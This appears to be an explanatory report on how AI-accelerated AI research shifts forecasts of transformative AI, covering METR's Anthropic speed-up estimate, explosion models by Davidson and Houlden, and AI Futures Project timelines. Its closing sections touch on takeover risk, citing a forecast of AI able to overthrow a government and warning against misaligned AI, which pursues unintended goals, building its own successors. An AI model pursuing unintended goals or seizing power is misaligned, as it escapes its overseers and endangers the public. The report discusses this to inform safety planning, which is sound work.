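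Language models have increased the number of papers too. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found that researchers posted between a third and 60% more manuscripts, depending on the field, after they apparently began using the models. Polished writing also stopped being a good sign of quality, which makes the extra papers harder to sort. Counts of new medicines measure progress better, but they lag by years. If trials and review take seven years, a drug that enters trials in 2026 would be approved in 2033, so we can learn almost nothing about today's AI from current approvals.

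### The materials study that MIT disavowed

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed for a few months to have measured AI's effect from the first idea to the finished product. It described an unnamed American company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists at randomly chosen times. Those with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. Newspapers reported the results, and two leading MIT economists praised the work.

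In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It didn't publish the details of its review, citing student privacy. The two economists withdrew their support.

Outsiders could not check the numbers, because they had neither the data nor the company's name. The numbers were still easy to believe, because they were large without being absurd and shrank between discovery and product, as you would expect if there were a bottleneck. After MIT's statement, anyone who used the 44% in a forecast needs another source, though the statement isn't evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists. The acceleration factors from self-driving laboratories can't replace the 44%, because they count experiments, which come well before a patent or product.

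## How does a research speed-up change forecasts of transformative AI?

We will learn little about today's AI from new drugs until the 2030s, so forecasters of transformative AI mostly watch how fast AI itself is improving. They have shortened several prominent timelines in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about 1.9 times as fast as before. How much the estimate should shorten timelines depends on how the pace of improvement changes from here.

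### From multiplier to date

Suppose a milestone is 10 years away at the old pace. If the progress multiplier stays constant, the wait is simply 10 divided by the multiplier, so a doubled pace brings the milestone to 5 years away. If the multiplier starts at m and doubles every year, the wait in years is

T = log₂(1 + 0.693 × D / m)

where D is the distance to the milestone in years at the old pace.

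| Progress multiplier | Years until the milestone |
|---|---|
| Constant at 1.3 | 7.7 |
| Constant at 2 | 5.0 |
| Constant at 3 | 3.3 |
| Starts at 1.3 and doubles every year | 2.7 |
| Starts at 2 and doubles every year | 2.2 |
| Starts at 3 and doubles every year | 1.7 |
| Starts at 2, doubles every year, stops at 4 | 2.8 |

Today's research speed multiplier matters much less if it is growing. Raising it from 1.3 to 3 brings transformative AI forward by more than four years if the multiplier stays constant, but by only about one year if it doubles annually. A multiplier that starts at 1.3 and doubles every year leads to transformative AI sooner than one that stays at 3. The forecast date therefore depends less on whether Anthropic's pace has risen by a factor of 1.4 or 1.9, which is disputed, than on whether that factor will double again.

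The ceiling on the research speed-up matters most for distant milestones. Suppose a milestone is 30 years away at the old pace. If research starts at twice that pace and its speed doubles every year, it reaches the milestone in 3.5 years. If a shortage of computing power limits research to four times the old pace, it takes 7.8 years.

Nobody knows how long a milestone would take without the research speed-up. A forecaster who said in 2024 that a milestone was ten years away may already have assumed that AI would help with the research. In that case, dividing the ten years by today's speed-up would count the same help twice.

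### When progress feeds on itself

Better AI adds research labour, but each improvement takes more labour to find than the last. Whether the research speed-up keeps growing depends on which effect is stronger.

In a company where AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether the next doubling comes sooner than the last depends on what economists call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If r is 2, total research has to grow by only 41% for software efficiency to double again. If r is 0.5, it has to grow fourfold, which takes even the doubled workforce longer than the last doubling took.

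Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, express this as

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The parameter p measures how much adding workers in parallel speeds up progress. They set it at about 0.3, so doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only about 23%. The table uses that value and keeps r fixed.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Effect on the pace |
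|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | Halves after about 2 doublings |
| 1 | The same | Stays constant |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | Doubles after 20 doublings |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | Doubles after about 5 doublings |

If r is just above 1, progress therefore accelerates, but not explosively. Software would have to become about a million times better before the pace of progress doubled.

### Simulating what follows automation

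Davidson and Houlden, who work with Forethought, simulated what would happen after AI took over AI research completely. They held computing power constant and assumed the same 900-fold workforce that Forethought had asked AI researchers to imagine. They also assumed that software, meaning every other source of progress, including algorithms and training data, had recently been doubling every three months.

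Each run begins with a jump in the pace, when the automated researchers start work. The program then calculates how long each further doubling takes. It lowers r a little every time, until r reaches zero at a limit beyond which software can't improve. Davidson and Houlden ran this many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Assumption | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
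| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Researchers' guesses and simple models |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Past gains in computer vision, adjusted |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with the human brain |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Mostly judgement |

In about 60% of the runs, AI made at least three years of progress in one year, and in about 20% it made at least ten. A year of progress here means a year of overall progress at the recent rate, to which software and computing power each contributed half. All progress in the simulation comes from software, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings.

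At the median values, most of the acceleration comes from the initial jump. If the pace rose eightfold and then stayed there, 24 doublings would take nine months, so progress would be very fast even if it did not feed on itself. Feedback changes that time only modestly, because r starts at 1.2 and soon falls below 1. It matters much more in runs with a high r, which produce the most extreme results. However, the estimate of an eightfold jump rests largely on a few researchers' guesses about a workforce that has never existed.

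The estimate of r is also fragile. Davidson and Houlden began with a measured value of about 1.4 for computer vision, meaning that the efficiency of algorithms doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research. They multiplied this by 2 because better training produces cleverer AI researchers as well as more of them, and by about 1.45 for improvements made after the main training run, which gave 4. They then lowered it to 3 because the number of chips would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy ideas at each new scale of hardware, and finally to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures. Without the factor of 2 for cleverness, the same steps end well below 1, so whether the feedback accelerates or fades depends on how much more useful a cleverer AI researcher is than an extra one. Davidson and Houlden inferred this from small machine-learning experiments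 and studies of human productivity.

The estimate of the distance to the limit is even more speculative. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning, and assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸. Matching the brain's efficiency would then make training 10,000 times more efficient. They add a further gain of 10,000 to 10 billion times for better data and freedom from biological constraints, such as slow signals between brain cells.

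Some of the simplifications make the simulation too slow and others make it too fast. Real companies would keep buying chips, which would speed up progress. But weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements before full automation, which would slow later progress, though a version of the simulation with a gradual build-up gave a similar overall result. The formula also sets no limit on how far labour can replace computing power, and it assumes that the company never pauses to check whether its new systems are safe. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

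### How strong is the feedback now?

The simulation starts only after people have stopped doing the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. In their model this happens if

(return to research) × (effect of AI on research) × (effect of algorithms on AI) > 1

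They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on AI, since making training 2.7 times more efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The product passes 1 if the middle term is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

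To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

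Even with a gain below 15% per point, AI can make research much faster while companies keep adding staff and chips, so METR's doubling is compatible with feedback that couldn't sustain itself. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Between March and October 2026, the gain reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 4 times to 12 times. If we treat those answers like the earlier ones, this threefold rise would pass the 15% threshold as long as the models gained fewer than eight points over those months. But the October poll is very rough evidence, and labour is only part of what research needs.

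Even feedback that passes the threshold may not last. If AI can improve only one of two algorithms that each account for half the cost of training, the total cost can fall by at most half, according to Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary speed-up a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with improvements that software can check with little computing power, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with those that can be checked only by training a large model.

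In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose. They list several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early, including data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In the group's forecasting model, AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste (the ability to choose which experiments are worth running), and finally improves itself with little human help.

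The group originally dated the first stage from METR's time horizon for coding tasks. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had serious weaknesses, because nobody knows what length of task an AI system must be able to complete before a company could do without human programmers. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They subtract 1 from the uplift to get the gain, and assume the gain doubles at a steady rate. An uplift of 1.5 then becomes 2, then 3, 5 and 9.

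Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic surprised the group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI assistance alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when AI will be good enough at AI research that a company would rather keep it than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

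| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gains reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research gain per point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

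The last method runs the full model many times with different assumptions and discards every run that doesn't match METR's estimate. This is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is basically sound. But it eliminated almost all the runs, so the February date comes from a small and unusual set. If the model was wrong for some other reason, those few runs could have matched by luck. The researchers are still investigating why their model missed the acceleration. Requiring the runs to also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026 gives a later date.

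The close agreement among the other methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. If METR's central estimate is too high, or if Anthropic's recent growth spurt was temporary, several of the dates would shift together. Most of these methods also leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late. Overall, the group judges that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

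A simpler version of the same model, with only eight parameters, gave a much later date. According to METR, Thomas Kwa used it in February 2026 to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. He made that forecast before the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, so it can't show how he would interpret that evidence.

### Patel, Erdil and Christiano

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, thought earlier this year that superintelligence would take at least most of a decade. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic, where, by the company's own count, Claude led more than 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

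The larger reason is the success of AI in mathematics, where it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Critics point out that AI still mostly proves what people ask it to prove, and seldom comes up with important new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so proved conjectures are only part of what they need. AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains a better model, and a persistent search that combines known ideas can often find one. Patel believes, for example, that researchers had most of the ideas behind the transformer before 2017, and cites an AI researcher who thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier.

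This is a good argument that AI can do valuable research without much originality. It is a weaker argument about speed, because a new training recipe, unlike a proof, can't be tested until chips are available.

Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a slower transition. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises his debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Davidson and Houlden note that in 2025 he and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software-driven explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. On Davidson and Houlden's scale, that would add only about one year of recent progress before AI development was again limited by chips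 or data.

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's. If nobody slows down, he sees a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
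| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within about two years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | AI could overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kwa's simple model | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
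| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Much of the apparent disagreement between forecasts comes from their use of different milestones. Erdil's 2040 and the AI Futures Project's 2027, for example, refer to different events. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's probabilities that AI will outperform experts before 2029 differ by a factor of about two or three, which both consider a fairly small gap.

### The record so far

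METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a small pilot study, published with the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, of what forecasters expected from automated AI research. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress by growth in effective compute, which combines extra computing power with better algorithms.

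The experts' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform people on month-long research projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. Most of their disagreement about speed therefore came from disagreement over whether AI would become that capable.

METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic makes this threefold acceleration look more likely, but it doesn't settle the question, because METR measured something different and its comparison period starts in 2024, after much of the pilot's baseline. Epoch AI's index had already begun to rise almost twice as fast that year, so the total increase over the earlier pace could be larger than the doubling METR found. The pace would still have to stay high for two years.

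Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
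| Todd, on the FrontierMath test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, on the LiveCodeBench Pro programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters, on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, on solving a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

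Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both tests. He says some of his error came from doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a reasonable way to treat a recent change, and forecasters face the same choice today with Anthropic's acceleration.

The scores don't show that the most aggressive forecast is always the best. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. Yet by their latest estimate, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of that scenario. The group's forecasts have also changed considerably within a year. In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028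 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Such changes are a proper response to new evidence, but they suggest that a date given to the nearest month will probably change again.

Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Their forecasting record is therefore a good reason to expect faster progress on tests and software than most people predict, but a much weaker reason to expect rapid change in factories and hospitals.

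### Three dates that can lie years apart

"Transformative AI by 2030" might mean that by then AI has automated AI research, that AI is better than experts at most tasks, or that the physical economy has changed enormously. A research speed-up shortens some of the gaps between these milestones more than others.

Suppose that at the old pace AI research would be automated in 3 years, AI would beat experts at most tasks in 6, and large physical effects would follow 10 years after that. If AI progress starts at twice the old pace and that multiplier doubles every year, the first two milestones arrive in 1.0 and 1.6 years, and the gap between them shrinks from 3 years to about 7 months. If AI makes physical change only 1.5 times as fast, the 10-year wait for large physical effects shrinks only to 6.7 years, so they are still 8.3 years away.

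The first gap could also be much longer than this. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI could become very good at optimising its own code while remaining poor at work where data are scarce and success is hard to judge. The feedback would continue, because it needs only the narrow capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though it might lead to discoveries that quickly make AI better at everything else, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples. The AI Futures Project is more confident of such broad gains, giving 35–65% odds that AI will surpass experts at nearly everything before 2028.

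Data on current use give little sign that the last date is near. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Executives may not forecast AI better than anyone else, but they decide how quickly their companies adopt it. Even if AI outperformed every expert, drug trials, construction and the law would also slow its effects.

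The forecasters in METR's pilot disagreed most about this last step. For each of four extreme outcomes, including world energy use halving or doubling in a single year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed AI progress would speed up threefold or tenfold, because the superforecasters doubted that the resulting AI would overcome physical obstacles and human opposition so quickly.

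### Less time to prepare

Faster AI progress leaves governments and safety researchers less time to respond to each advance. If AI makes three years of progress in one, it will advance by four and a half years at the old pace while a law that takes 18 months is written and passed. The law will then apply to much more advanced systems than its drafters had in mind. The same problem affects a safety test that takes six months to develop. AI may speed up safety research too, but people will still need time to decide whether to trust the results.

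Cunningham and colleagues expect a rapid acceleration to make several problems worse. Workers would have less time to change jobs, and regulators and courts would fall further behind. A company or government could quickly turn a small technical lead into a very large advantage. Developers would also have less time to add safeguards against misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

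The date of automated AI research therefore matters for safety even if the physical economy hardly changes for years afterwards. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align AI that can replace their researchers, and that using a misaligned system to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also think China could probably steal the training methods, and perhaps the model itself. They want an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. Christiano would pause work on better algorithms at the frontier until security and alignment catch up.

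Such a pause would also change the forecasts, since the AI Futures Project assumes no substantial slowdown in its dates, and Davidson and Houlden assume no stops for safety checks in their simulation. Politics may slow development even without an agreement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

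People who expect transformative AI later may see just as much need to prepare for it. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 calls for a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty on superintelligence.
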